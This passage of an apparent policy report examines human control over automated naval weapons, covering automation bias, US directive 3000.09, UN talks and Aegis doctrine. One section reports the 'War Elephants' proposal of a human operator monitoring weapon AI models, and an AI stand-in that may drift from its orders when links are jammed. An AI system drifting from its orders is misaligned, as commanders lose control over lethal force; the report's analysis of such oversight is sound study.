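The programme's prototype displays were meant to support this way of thinking by setting out the evidence for and against treating a contact as a threat, along with the assumptions behind each interpretation. They plotted the contact's recent movements so that an officer could see a climb or a descent without comparing numbers. TADMUS also trained teams to pass on important information before being asked and to summarise the situation regularly. These ideas still look sound, because they give an officer something to check besides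 the machine's conclusion.

Sarter and Schroeder, cited by Cummings and Guerlain, studied pilots facing ice on their aircraft. Pilots with accurate computer advice did better than those without any, and pilots with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended displays that show the state of the aircraft rather than recommend an action, unless the advice is perfectly reliable. At sea, the equivalent display would show that a contact is climbing and sending a civilian code, and leave the officer to draw the conclusion. A crew watching an approaching airliner often has time to work this way, but a crew with three seconds to respond to a supersonic missile does not.

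British researchers found a simpler display problem in the Intelligent Ship project, in which military advisers worked with several AI programs in a simulated naval scenario. Tate and Cooke report in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* that operators' trust and awareness suffered when they couldn't tell whether a program was still calculating or had failed to find an answer. In air defence, an operator could waste most of the available time waiting for advice that never comes. A display can prevent this by showing that the program has failed or how long it still needs. The project did not use realistic data, so its results are weak evidence of how such a team would cope with noisy sensors.

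The value of explanations is harder to judge. In the Israeli experiments, extra detail made people as willing to accept information from the AI system as from a human officer, but a good explanation should make people more likely to accept correct advice and less likely to accept wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

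This is a concern for advisers that use language models, which can produce a fluent reason for almost any recommendation. The experiments described here did not test such an adviser. In a second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues found that people trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike, although both gave random advice. A conversational adviser might also gain trust by seeming human. It would be slow to use, since reading a 50-word explanation takes about 12 seconds, which is as long as some American captains in the Red Sea had for the whole decision.

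### Showing uncertainty and asking for a second opinion

A display could show the officer how likely an alarm is to be right. For the classifier in the strait, that figure is 44%. Showing "95% accurate" would be true but badly misleading. To calculate the likelihood, the software must estimate how many nearby contacts are hostile and update that estimate when the ship moves from open battle into a busy strait. The software must also account for faults, such as the unreliable identification equipment aboard USS Gettysburg.

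The cadets gave more weight to a well-tested adviser, which suggests that trained people would use such information. The comparison group did not, so a percentage on a screen may achieve little without training. Even with an uncertain estimate, the officer still has to decide whether a 44% chance justifies firing.

A second check can be very effective, but only if it is independent of the first. Suppose a second classifier has the same accuracy but uses different sensors and makes unrelated mistakes. If the ship acts only when both classifiers raise an alarm, 94% of those alarms will be right, compared with 44% with one classifier. However, the pair will miss almost 10% of hostile contacts instead of 5%. If the second classifier repeats half of the first one's false alarms, only 60% of their joint alarms will be right.

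A sailor who reads the same screen after hearing a colleague shout "hostile" does not provide an independent check. The second person should look at the raw data and record a judgement before learning what the first person or the machine concluded. If both people work at the same time, this need not take much longer than a single check.

### Requiring a reason to fire

A captain could require the officer who recommends firing to give one piece of evidence other than the machine's label. "It has turned towards us and its altitude is falling" would be enough if the officer had just read those figures. The rule fits Romeo and Conti's finding about independent verification, and it might have exposed the false altitude report aboard Vincennes.

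Following the rule takes several seconds, so it suits aircraft and small boats better than sea-skimming missiles. Officers might also come to follow it by rote, saying that a contact is closing and not answering its radio, which can be true of an airliner on its normal route. To be useful, the reason they give has to be one that would probably be false if the contact were harmless.

### Watching the machine instead of the contact

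Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) propose in *War Elephants* that a separate person check the machine. Armies that used elephants in battle divided the work between a handler, or mahout, who controlled the animal, and soldiers who fought from its back. Similarly, an "AI operator" would watch how the weapons' software behaves over time while other people fight the battle.

The operator would have several models, built differently or trained on different data, and would run them side by side where possible. Displays would show their outputs and some of the activity inside their neural networks. If one model began to behave strangely, the operator could switch to another, fall back on simple rules or turn the AI off. If many models showed the same anomaly at once, the weapons would have to stop fighting immediately.

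The main advantage is that the operator has minutes or hours, rather than seconds, to notice a problem. The classifier in the strait raises about four alarms for every 50 contacts. If it suddenly raised 15, the operator could suspect that something had changed without knowing which alarms were false. The cause might be a real attack or failing software, and the operator could warn the officer before the next decision to fire. Someone doing this job for identification equipment could have told Gettysburg's watch about the equipment's faults.

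*War Elephants* presents a concept that Feldman and colleagues have not tested in an experiment. They expect a good model's internal activity to look complex without being chaotic, but they give no threshold at which an operator should intervene. Models with different designs may still make the same mistake if they depend on the same radar. The operator would also need time to learn how each model behaves, which is difficult if the navy updates the software often.

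The plan for jamming is the least convincing part of Feldman and colleagues' proposal. They would train a second AI to imitate the human operators and take over when the weapons lose contact with them. It would learn the operators' habits, including their mistakes, and would be in charge when nobody could correct it. Feldman and colleagues recognise that it may drift from its orders, so they add conventional software that could withdraw the weapons after too long without supervision. That fallback is easier to justify because engineers can test a fixed rule in advance.

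Even a skilled AI operator would be better at catching patterns than single errors. If a classifier mislabels one airliner in an otherwise normal afternoon, the operator sees nothing unusual, so the officer about to fire still has to find the mistake.

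## How much human control over weapons do states require?

No treaty requires a person to approve each shot a warship fires, and neither does the United States. States broadly agree that people must remain responsible for attacks, but they disagree about what those people must know and do, and how long before the shot they may do it.

### Three standards

Most campaigners want "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but its supporters generally mean that people must have enough understanding, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. The case for it rests on accountability. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to a UN expert group in March, that nobody can be properly accountable for a weapon without such control. In another statement, the coalition said that a key part of control is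 an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects in the setting where people use it. The Patriot crews of 2003 would not have met that standard, because they had learned to trust a computer whose mistakes they could not recognise.

The standard of "meaningful" human control doesn't settle the hard cases. A strict reading would forbid automatic fire at a supersonic missile, leaving the crew almost defenceless, while a loose one would accept a sailor with three seconds to use a veto. Human approval doesn't prove control either. The captain of USS Vincennes turned the firing key himself and could have held fire, but he had false information about the aircraft.

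The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The main advantage of this wording is that the amount of judgment can vary with the weapon and the situation. A gun that shoots only at incoming missiles needs less supervision than a boat that selects crewed vessels as targets in a busy strait, and a single fixed requirement would probably be too strict for the gun or too lax for the boat. But the Pentagon decides what is appropriate for the weapons it wants, and the phrase has never had a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. An outsider would therefore find it hard to show that the Pentagon had broken the rule.

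"Meaningful human command" applies the test of human control to the commander's prior decision rather than to each shot. A captain would decide in advance which targets a system may attack, where and for how long, and would answer for whatever it did within those limits. This suits ship defence because the captain can spend an hour on the decision instead of nine seconds. The officers in Whitely's imaginary night attack work this way when they enter their instructions beforehand.

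A decision made in advance depends on the accuracy of the commander's forecast, though. Aboard USS Gettysburg, an order to fire automatically at unidentified aircraft approaching the carrier might have looked reasonable at dusk, but it could have killed returning pilots a few hours later because the ship's IFF was unreliable. Commanders therefore need a way to cancel such an order when circumstances change, which is difficult if the weapon is on a boat whose communications the enemy has jammed.

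The table applies each standard to four cases as its supporters would probably read it.

| Case | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Meaningful human command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx fires at a missile while a sailor watches | Usually acceptable, because the targets and the area are narrow | Acceptable | Acceptable if the captain chose the automatic mode for a known threat |
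| An explosive boat steers itself to a pier that planners chose | Acceptable if they can predict the effects | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| A ship fires automatically at unidentified aircraft near an airliner route | Not acceptable | Hard to justify, but no fixed rule against it | Acceptable only if the captain's limits reliably exclude airliners |
| An armed boat with no radio link searches an area for enemy craft | Not acceptable to most supporters | Possible after testing and senior approval | Acceptable within limits of time, place and target |

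### The American directive

The U.S. Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The latest published version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), sets conditions for design, testing and training. It requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons individually, but does not ban any category of weapon.

Whether a weapon needs their approval depends mostly on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, and choose when to fire, as long as an operator has selected what it will attack. The operator may select a group, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, but not a general type of target. If an officer orders armed boats to attack six craft that have just left a certain harbour, the weapons are semi-autonomous, even if software decides which craft to hit first. If the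 order is to attack any craft of the same model in the area, the weapons are autonomous.

Homing missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker finds only the chosen target. The classification therefore depends partly on how a crew uses the missile. An anti-ship missile might clearly qualify on an empty sea but be a doubtful case in a crowded strait, where its seeker could find a tanker first.

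Some naval weapons fall outside the directive. It excludes mines, so it would not cover American minelaying like that carried out by Ukraine's Sea Babies in 2023. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, and an explosive boat steered remotely until impact probably qualifies. The exclusion would be much harder to claim for a boat that can finish the attack by itself after losing its link.

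Weapons that the directive covers must complete their engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't, they must break off or get further instructions from an operator. A boat that has lost contact with its operator would have to break off. Operators must also be able to see the system's status and know how to switch its functions on and off.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior Pentagon officials twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. The head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, joined by the head of research the first time and the head of acquisition the second. They must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target, that testing has included possible enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have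 reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to its software, mission, targets or surroundings can require another review. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole process.

Phalanx does not need this review when it defends a crewed ship in automatic mode. The directive exempts supervised weapons that protect crewed ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave very little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. The weapon does not have to be aboard the ship it defends, but it may target only "materiel", meaning equipment. The exemption is easy to justify for missiles, since they carry nobody and the ship's crew may die if the gun fires too late. It is less convincing for boats, because a speedboat is equipment even with people aboard, so the exemption does not clearly rule out automatic fire on a crewed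 boat.

Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels on operations, but it omits the condition that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack. Read literally, it allows more latitude in defending uncrewed vessels than in defending crewed ones. The drafters may not have intended this, but it would matter in a clash like the one over the Saildrone in September 2026, in which the only people at risk may have been on the attacking boats.

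Both exemptions remove only the senior review. The requirements for testing, training, legal review and human judgement still apply, and officials must document why a weapon qualifies. Commanders also need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in another way, so a captain may not use a defensive gun to seek out targets without that approval.

Other evidence suggests that the Pentagon does not always follow its own guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for 10 of more than 300 military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, although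 the directive makes monitoring a condition of approval for weapons that need the second senior review. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach staff about the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026.

### The new targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for joint targeting, the procedure by which American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the text, but Bloomberg gained access to it, and NDTV carried its report. The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop, who initiates actions. It forecasts a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

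These passages come from a chapter about the future and don't authorise any particular weapon. The drafters warn against relying too heavily on AI output and hold commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, a standard close to meaningful human command. They write that AI-assisted decisions require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine contains none.

Joint targeting mostly concerns attacks that commanders choose to make, so the change matters more for strikes like the one on Bandar Abbas, where the argument from speed is weak, than for a ship shooting down a missile. AI could still help with such strikes. Targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that software could compare targets with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. In the Iran war, a strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab and killed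 an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Bloomberg could not establish whether the new doctrine reflected lessons from the war.

A Pentagon official said in response to Bloomberg's report that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The second statement can be true even though Phalanx fires by itself, if the official does not count a gun that follows fixed rules as AI. The first is harder to reconcile with Phalanx's automatic mode, which leaves the sailor on the loop, though the official may not have regarded shooting down a missile as a critical operational decision. Both statements describe what the Pentagon does now, and the directive would not prevent it from adopting AI that selects targets.

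### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text had become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a new version without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

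The memorandum partly indicates what the update should contain, since it aims for the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" (quoted in CNA's *US says it will speed development and use of AI*). Respecting the chain of command is a weaker condition than human control over each attack, because a weapon could follow a captain's general order and still select every target itself. Congressional Democrats worried that the administration wanted to weaken safety protocols and human input (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

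Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit. But he said people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered" (quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). This could be a stricter condition than requiring a person's quick approval, since it calls for evidence about how the weapon behaves, but it would depend heavily on how well the weapon is tested.

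Companies that supply the software are unlikely to impose a stricter standard. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked the military to agree by contract not to use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policies on military AI.

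### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the American standard more precise in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds technical requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop an attack and take manual control through a fail-safe, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also put the directive's review process into law and prohibit the use of AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

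These records would help investigators of accidents at sea, as the Aegis data did in the Vincennes case. The draft also calls for a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which might eventually show how often crews and machines nearly attack the wrong target.

However, the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that has to check the tests. It is also unclear whether the supervision requirement would allow a boat that an operator can supervise while the radio works but that attacks alone when it doesn't. Such a boat might comply if the law requires only the ability to supervise.

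Congress had not settled the bill by early December. The committee's draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests the command could struggle to win support in the final bill. The Pentagon still wants the command to begin work by October 2027, according to a memo described in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The milestones Vincent lists include careers in robotics and the choice of a commander, but not a new autonomy policy.

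### Britain, China and Russia

Russia's position gives each state the most discretion. At a UN meeting in September 2026, its delegate said that human control was important for obeying the law of war but that each state should choose its form. The delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to an automatic transcript titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (United Nations). Under this approach, the Russian navy could decide that a captain's order to switch on an automatic weapon was enough control.

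In 2022 Britain said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". As with the American phrase, how much involvement is enough depends on the situation. At the September meeting the British delegate asked for further talks that could win broad support, but did not repeat the phrase or call for a treaty.

China has been more willing to discuss a ban, although a narrow one. In 2022 it proposed prohibiting weapons that kill without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, strike indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all these features to be banned, the ban would apply to almost nothing a navy might want. It would not cover an armed boat with a working recall command, for example. In September 2026 China supported developing rules further through talks in which every state must agree.

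Diplomatic statements are weak evidence of practice at sea because they don't include the orders given to British, Chinese or Russian captains. They do show that the three governments differ less over Phalanx than their wording implies, since none of their stated positions would clearly forbid a supervised gun from shooting down a missile.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, wants a treaty to limit what autonomous weapons may attack. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Under the proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", which are objects that are lawful targets because of what they are, such as warships and missiles. They could not attack objects that are lawful targets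 only because of their location, purpose or use.

On a warship, the proposal would allow automatic fire at missiles and perhaps at an enemy frigate, but not at a fishing boat that fighters had armed or a merchant ship carrying military cargo, even if an officer could lawfully order those attacks. It is easier to apply than an argument over how much control is meaningful, because engineers and captains can turn it into a list of permitted targets.

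The list of permitted targets would be least helpful against a mixed group of small boats. If some were naval craft and others armed fishing boats, a person would have to decide about the fishing boats while the rest closed in. The rule also depends on correct identification. In 2003, a Patriot computer classified a British jet as a missile, and under this rule it would have treated the jet as a permitted target.

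### What the UN talks decided

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. The existing law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, but the convention has no protocol specifically on them.

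After three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible agreement on 4 September 2026. The elements included a requirement for "control and human judgment", measures to make a weapon's effects understandable, and provisions on accountability. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

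Governments read the new wording differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye told the group that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use (United Nations). Türkiye's reading would allow for meaningful human command.

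The United States and Russia got several stronger provisions removed on the last day, according to a Washington Post report relayed in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026). One would have required a person to verify AI-identified military targets before an attack. Others would have required systems to work "predictably" and "reliably". Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи* adds that the changes took about 15 hours in a closed session, and that each of the two delegations brought about 10 lawyers, twice as many as other countries. The Post relied on unnamed sources, but Austria's delegate publicly complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs.

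The verification rule would have required a person to check every target that AI identified. No crew could follow this rule against a supersonic missile, but negotiators could have made an exception for incoming missiles and kept the check for ships, aircraft and boats. Removing the rule altogether also ended protection for the contacts that crews are most likely to misidentify.

The convention's members began their five-yearly review conference on 16 November and finished early on 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal treaty negotiations but could not win consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

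Under the compromise, the expert group has two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

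The result improves on another round of open-ended discussion because governments now have a task and a date. But it imposes no new limit on warships before 2028, and the same three opponents can still prevent the group from recommending a binding protocol. Even if they relent, a protocol would bind only the states that join it.

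## What can be settled in orders before the first shot?

Until states agree on a treaty, most limits on automatic weapons at sea will come from orders that navies and their captains write. They can prepare many of these orders months before a fight.

Armed forces have handed part of an attack over to a weapon in advance since at least May 1943, when the American Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo was first used in combat. After an aircraft dropped it, the torpedo listened for a German submarine and homed on the sound, according to a short history by the Washington think tank CNAS (2021). The aircrew's last decision was when and where to drop it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that armed forces have used autonomy in weapons for decades, although political debate often treats it as a future problem.

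### How Aegis doctrine statements work

*Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) gives the fullest public description. Scharre interviewed Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS Ramage, and watched sailors run mock engagements in a Navy simulator.

A doctrine statement is a rule that the crew enters before a fight to control how the combat system treats contacts that meet set criteria. In Aegis, these statements govern Command and Decision, the computer that runs the radar and the weapons. The crew can control an engagement manually or use one of three kinds of doctrine.

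| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the contact | Directs the whole engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Calculates part of the firing solution, meaning how to hit the target | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Does more of the preparation | Must still take a positive action before the ship fires |
| Auto-Special | Fires at contacts that meet the criteria | Watches, and can intervene |

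Only Auto-Special puts the crew on the loop. A captain can mix the settings, for example by using Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning.

The work starts months before a deployment. A doctrine review board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis studies the expected missions and regional intelligence, then recommends a set of doctrine statements. The captain approves them. Some are for ordinary conditions, when the crew has time to assess each threat, and others are for "saturation", when threats arrive faster than the ten or twelve people on watch can handle them. The crew can group the saturation statements and activate them all with one button.

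When the ship reaches the region, the crew disables the weapons and tests the statements against real traffic to see whether anything there would make the ship fire in peacetime. The crew disables the weapons with a key called the fire inhibit switch. No firing voltage can reach them when the key is out or turned to its red position.

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, though the captain can delegate this authority in writing to the tactical action officer on watch. Galluch was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, as long as it was tested and ready. The tactical action officer can stop the ship from firing by turning the key back to red, even in Auto-Special. The crew can also destroy a missile in flight, as Galluch's team did in the simulator.

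In that demonstration, a manual shot took well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and in Auto-Special the missiles left within a few seconds. The tactical action officer turned the key to green just before each shot and back to red right after, so a person was closely involved even in the automatic mode. But the team was expecting a single contact each time. In a real saturation attack, the key would have to stay green, or the automatic mode would lose its advantage.

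In Scharre's account, Aegis doctrine records what the captain wants, while Patriot crews in 2003 chose among a handful of modes whose rules the software's designers had written years earlier. The second lieutenant who decided to fire in the first fatal Patriot shootdown was 22 and fresh from training, whereas Galluch had served for 18 years before taking command of Ramage.

The contrast is useful, but it relies heavily on one experienced captain's description of how the Navy ought to work. Scharre also suggests that well-written doctrine would not have triggered an attack on the airliner in 1988, because the plane was on a commercial route and sending a civilian code. But that depends on who wrote the doctrine, since a review board could have copied the regional command's assumption that tracks from Iran were hostile.

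### Weapons free, tight and hold

A commander who coordinates several ships can also set a weapons-control state for all of them. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at any contact they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at contacts they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

An unidentified contact is a permitted target under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Sailors rarely take weapons free literally, and they know that it isn't meant to cover fishing boats. Software would apply the order as written and treat a fishing boat as a permitted target, because the boat has no military transponder to identify it as friendly by IFF.

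For an armed uncrewed vessel, a "weapons free" order would have to list the targets it covers, such as missiles in flight or craft inside an area that civilian traffic has left. "Weapons tight" would have to specify which sensor readings count as identification and how old they may be. "Weapons hold" is the hardest to rewrite because it allows self-defence, and the vessel has no crew aboard to defend. The commander has to decide whether it may fire to protect itself or only to protect people elsewhere.

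### Rules of engagement and planned responses

A captain's doctrine may not allow more than the rules of engagement do. According to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference for military lawyers, the US defense secretary approves the American standing rules and can supplement them for a region, mission or operation through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Many national rules are classified. The IIHL, an institute in Sanremo that teaches the law of war, published an open handbook of rules partly because officers from different countries could not discuss their own rules.

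Navies also differ in how they frame the rules. *A void and a challenge* (2026), an Indian study of confrontations at sea short of armed conflict, describes a "permissive" approach in which commanders may do whatever is required unless a rule prohibits it. A restrictive approach allows only what the rules authorise. Permissive rules rely on the reader's judgement of what is reasonable, so they suit an experienced captain but are a poor basis for software. Even a navy that gives its captains permissive rules should give its uncrewed vessels restrictive ones.

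Whoever writes the list has to turn "hostile intent" into signs that a sensor can detect, such as a boat's speed and whether it keeps coming after a warning. These signs leave out context that an officer might remember, for example that the same boat came past yesterday and did no harm.

Crews also rehearse planned responses to sudden events. When a missile alarm sounds, the ship may turn, launch decoys and assign weapons without discussion. Sailors can drop a planned response when it obviously doesn't fit, but an uncrewed vessel will carry on unless its orders specify when to stop. The orders might tell it to stop after a set time, or if it loses track of its target, runs low on fuel or has a friendly vessel in the line of fire.

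### Missions written as checkable steps

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have developed a way to write missions for uncrewed vehicles that an officer can read and a computer can check. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) applies it to four scenarios. Raytheon, which makes missiles, funded the study and employed Wu.

A mission consists of phases such as launch, search, warning and return. Each phase ends in success, failure or exception, and the order specifies what to do next in each case. An exception is an actual or impending breach of a constraint, such as entering a forbidden area or lacking a required permission.

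The simple structure reflects earlier experience. In the 1990s the school's underwater vehicle Phoenix used software that imitated a submarine commander's reasoning, and the researchers found they could not, in general, prove such software correct for a given mission. Its successor, Aries, followed a fixed set of steps, so they could check every possible outcome. A mission with eight phases and no loops has at most 3⁸, or 6,561, paths, which a computer can easily check.

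Planners first draw the phases as a diagram, then write them in a structured command language. Software converts this into logical statements and looks for contradictions or missing steps, and a simulator plays the mission through. The four scenarios become progressively harder:

- A drone helps to recover a sailor who has fallen overboard. It works close to the ship, where an operator can take manual control.
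- A drone finds and tracks a distant lifeboat, with default instructions for when communications fail.
- Armed vehicles chase pirates who are attacking a merchant ship. They warn the pirates first, and a human commander must confirm the identification and order lethal force.
- An enemy makes a hospital ship appear to be giving off a warship's radar signals, hoping that the vehicles guarding a naval force will attack it.

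Brutzman and colleagues wrote the hospital-ship mission in two versions. In the first, the vehicles detect the signal and attack at once, which would be a war crime. In the second, they check the signal against other information and need a person's permission to fire. They don't get permission, so they report the threat and search for the real enemy.

The machine-readable order for the pirate mission, *PiratesSeizingMerchantDefense.xml* (Brutzman, 2019), calls for a counterattack "if escalation of hostilities is warranted". No sensor can measure whether escalation is warranted, so the order depends on the steps that send this question to a person.

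In December 2020 the project demonstrated a program that runs through every path of a mission. A test log from the Naval Postgraduate School shows that such a check found a possible endless loop in the lifeboat mission. The drone could keep returning to the previous phase if no other vessel relieved it and no new task arrived. Both hospital-ship missions passed, with 93 paths each and no endless loops. One of them was the version that attacks the hospital ship, which could pass because a check for loops does not test whether a mission's decisions are right.

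The project has other checks, but queries to confirm that a mission contains the necessary ethical constraints are listed as future work on its web page, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*. The page lists presentations up to 2022 and gives field trials and certification as next steps. Brutzman's flyer *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* also describes demonstrations in tests and simulation, with field experiments to follow. The evidence supports the claim that planners can find gaps in an order before anyone sails, but it doesn't show that a vessel at sea would identify contacts well enough to follow the order correctly.

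### Advance control directives

Someone must be accountable for an order, even if it is logically complete. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders sign an "advance control directive" before they send out an autonomous system. The proposal is based on the medical directive in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

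The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the conditions it can operate in, the missions it may carry out and the legal obligations that apply. It would record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of a damaged vessel and the records investigators would need.

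Commanders would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would watch simulations of fast engagements slowed down and long patrols sped up, so that they could follow each decision at a human pace. The simulations could include sensor errors and delayed messages to show how the system behaves when its information is poor. The commander who signs the directive would need to know the system intimately. More senior commanders would need to understand its main decision points and would accept ultimate responsibility for deploying it.

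Devitt argues that people are morally responsible only if they are free to decide, know the circumstances and can act on their decision. An officer who no longer meets these conditions because a complex system has reduced their role is a "cooked apple", someone who takes the blame without having had real control. Signing a directive wouldn't be enough to prevent this. Doctors and courts give more weight to a medical directive when the patient has had repeated, well-informed conversations with experts, and Devitt thinks military directives should meet a similar standard.

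The medical comparison also gives reason for caution. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, since patients' conditions change quickly and in ways nobody planned for. Devitt replies that a machine won't change its mind as a patient might, and that commanders can restrict it to functions they understand. This only partly answers the problem, because the situation in a strait can change as fast as a patient's condition. Devitt has not tried the proposed framework on a real deployment.

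### An order for an armed boat in a busy strait

Suppose a frigate is escorting merchant ships through a busy strait during a shaky ceasefire. An armed USV screens it from about 4 km away, on the side facing the hostile coast. The USV's machine gun is effective to 1 km. The captain might give the following order, in which all figures are illustrative.

| Item | Order |
|---|---|
| Area | Stay 3 to 5 km from the frigate and outside the hostile state's waters. Never fire with another vessel in the line of fire |
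| Duration | 06:00 to 10:00. Permission to fire lapses every 30 minutes unless the tactical action officer renews it |
| Permitted targets | Craft under 20 metres long that are attacking the frigate or its convoy, or are about to. No aircraft |
| Identification | Radar and camera agree on where the contact is and how it is moving. It has also fired or aimed a weapon, or has kept closing at over 25 knots after a radio call, a light signal and a warning burst |
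| Permission | The tactical action officer looks at the camera picture and approves each target |
| Shot limit | One warning burst and two aimed bursts per target, each of 20 rounds. No more than 200 rounds in all |
| Sensors disagree | Hold fire, keep tracking and send both readings to the frigate |
| Cease-fire signal | "Hold fire", by voice to the frigate and by coded message to the boat |
| Changes | Anyone on watch may stop the firing. The tactical action officer may tighten the order, but only the captain may loosen it, in writing |

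The captain could loosen the order only within the rules of engagement and the Delegated Autonomy Level the fleet had set. The order is fairly cautious, since the boat needs a person's approval to fire and may not fire when it loses its link.

A fishing boat approaches first, turning towards the frigate at 8 knots to collect a net and ignoring the radio. It is too slow to meet the criteria and no weapon is visible, so it triggers only a report. A fishing crew hurrying home at 28 knots would be in more danger. They might miss the radio call and the light, but most people would stop or turn away after a warning burst. If the software mistook a pole on deck for a rocket launcher, the tactical action officer would have to notice the mistake in the camera picture. Experiments on automation bias suggest that an unsure officer might well accept the label.

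Next, an attack boat packed with explosives approaches at 35 knots. The frigate calls it by radio when it is 8 km away. It comes within the USV's gun range 167 seconds later, about 5 km from the frigate, and ignores the light signal and the warning burst. After another 111 seconds, it will have passed the USV and left its gun range. If the crew waits 15 seconds to see whether the warning works, the officer has about a minute and a half to look, approve the target and let the gun fire. If the bursts miss, the frigate has to stop the attacker with its own guns, under separate orders.

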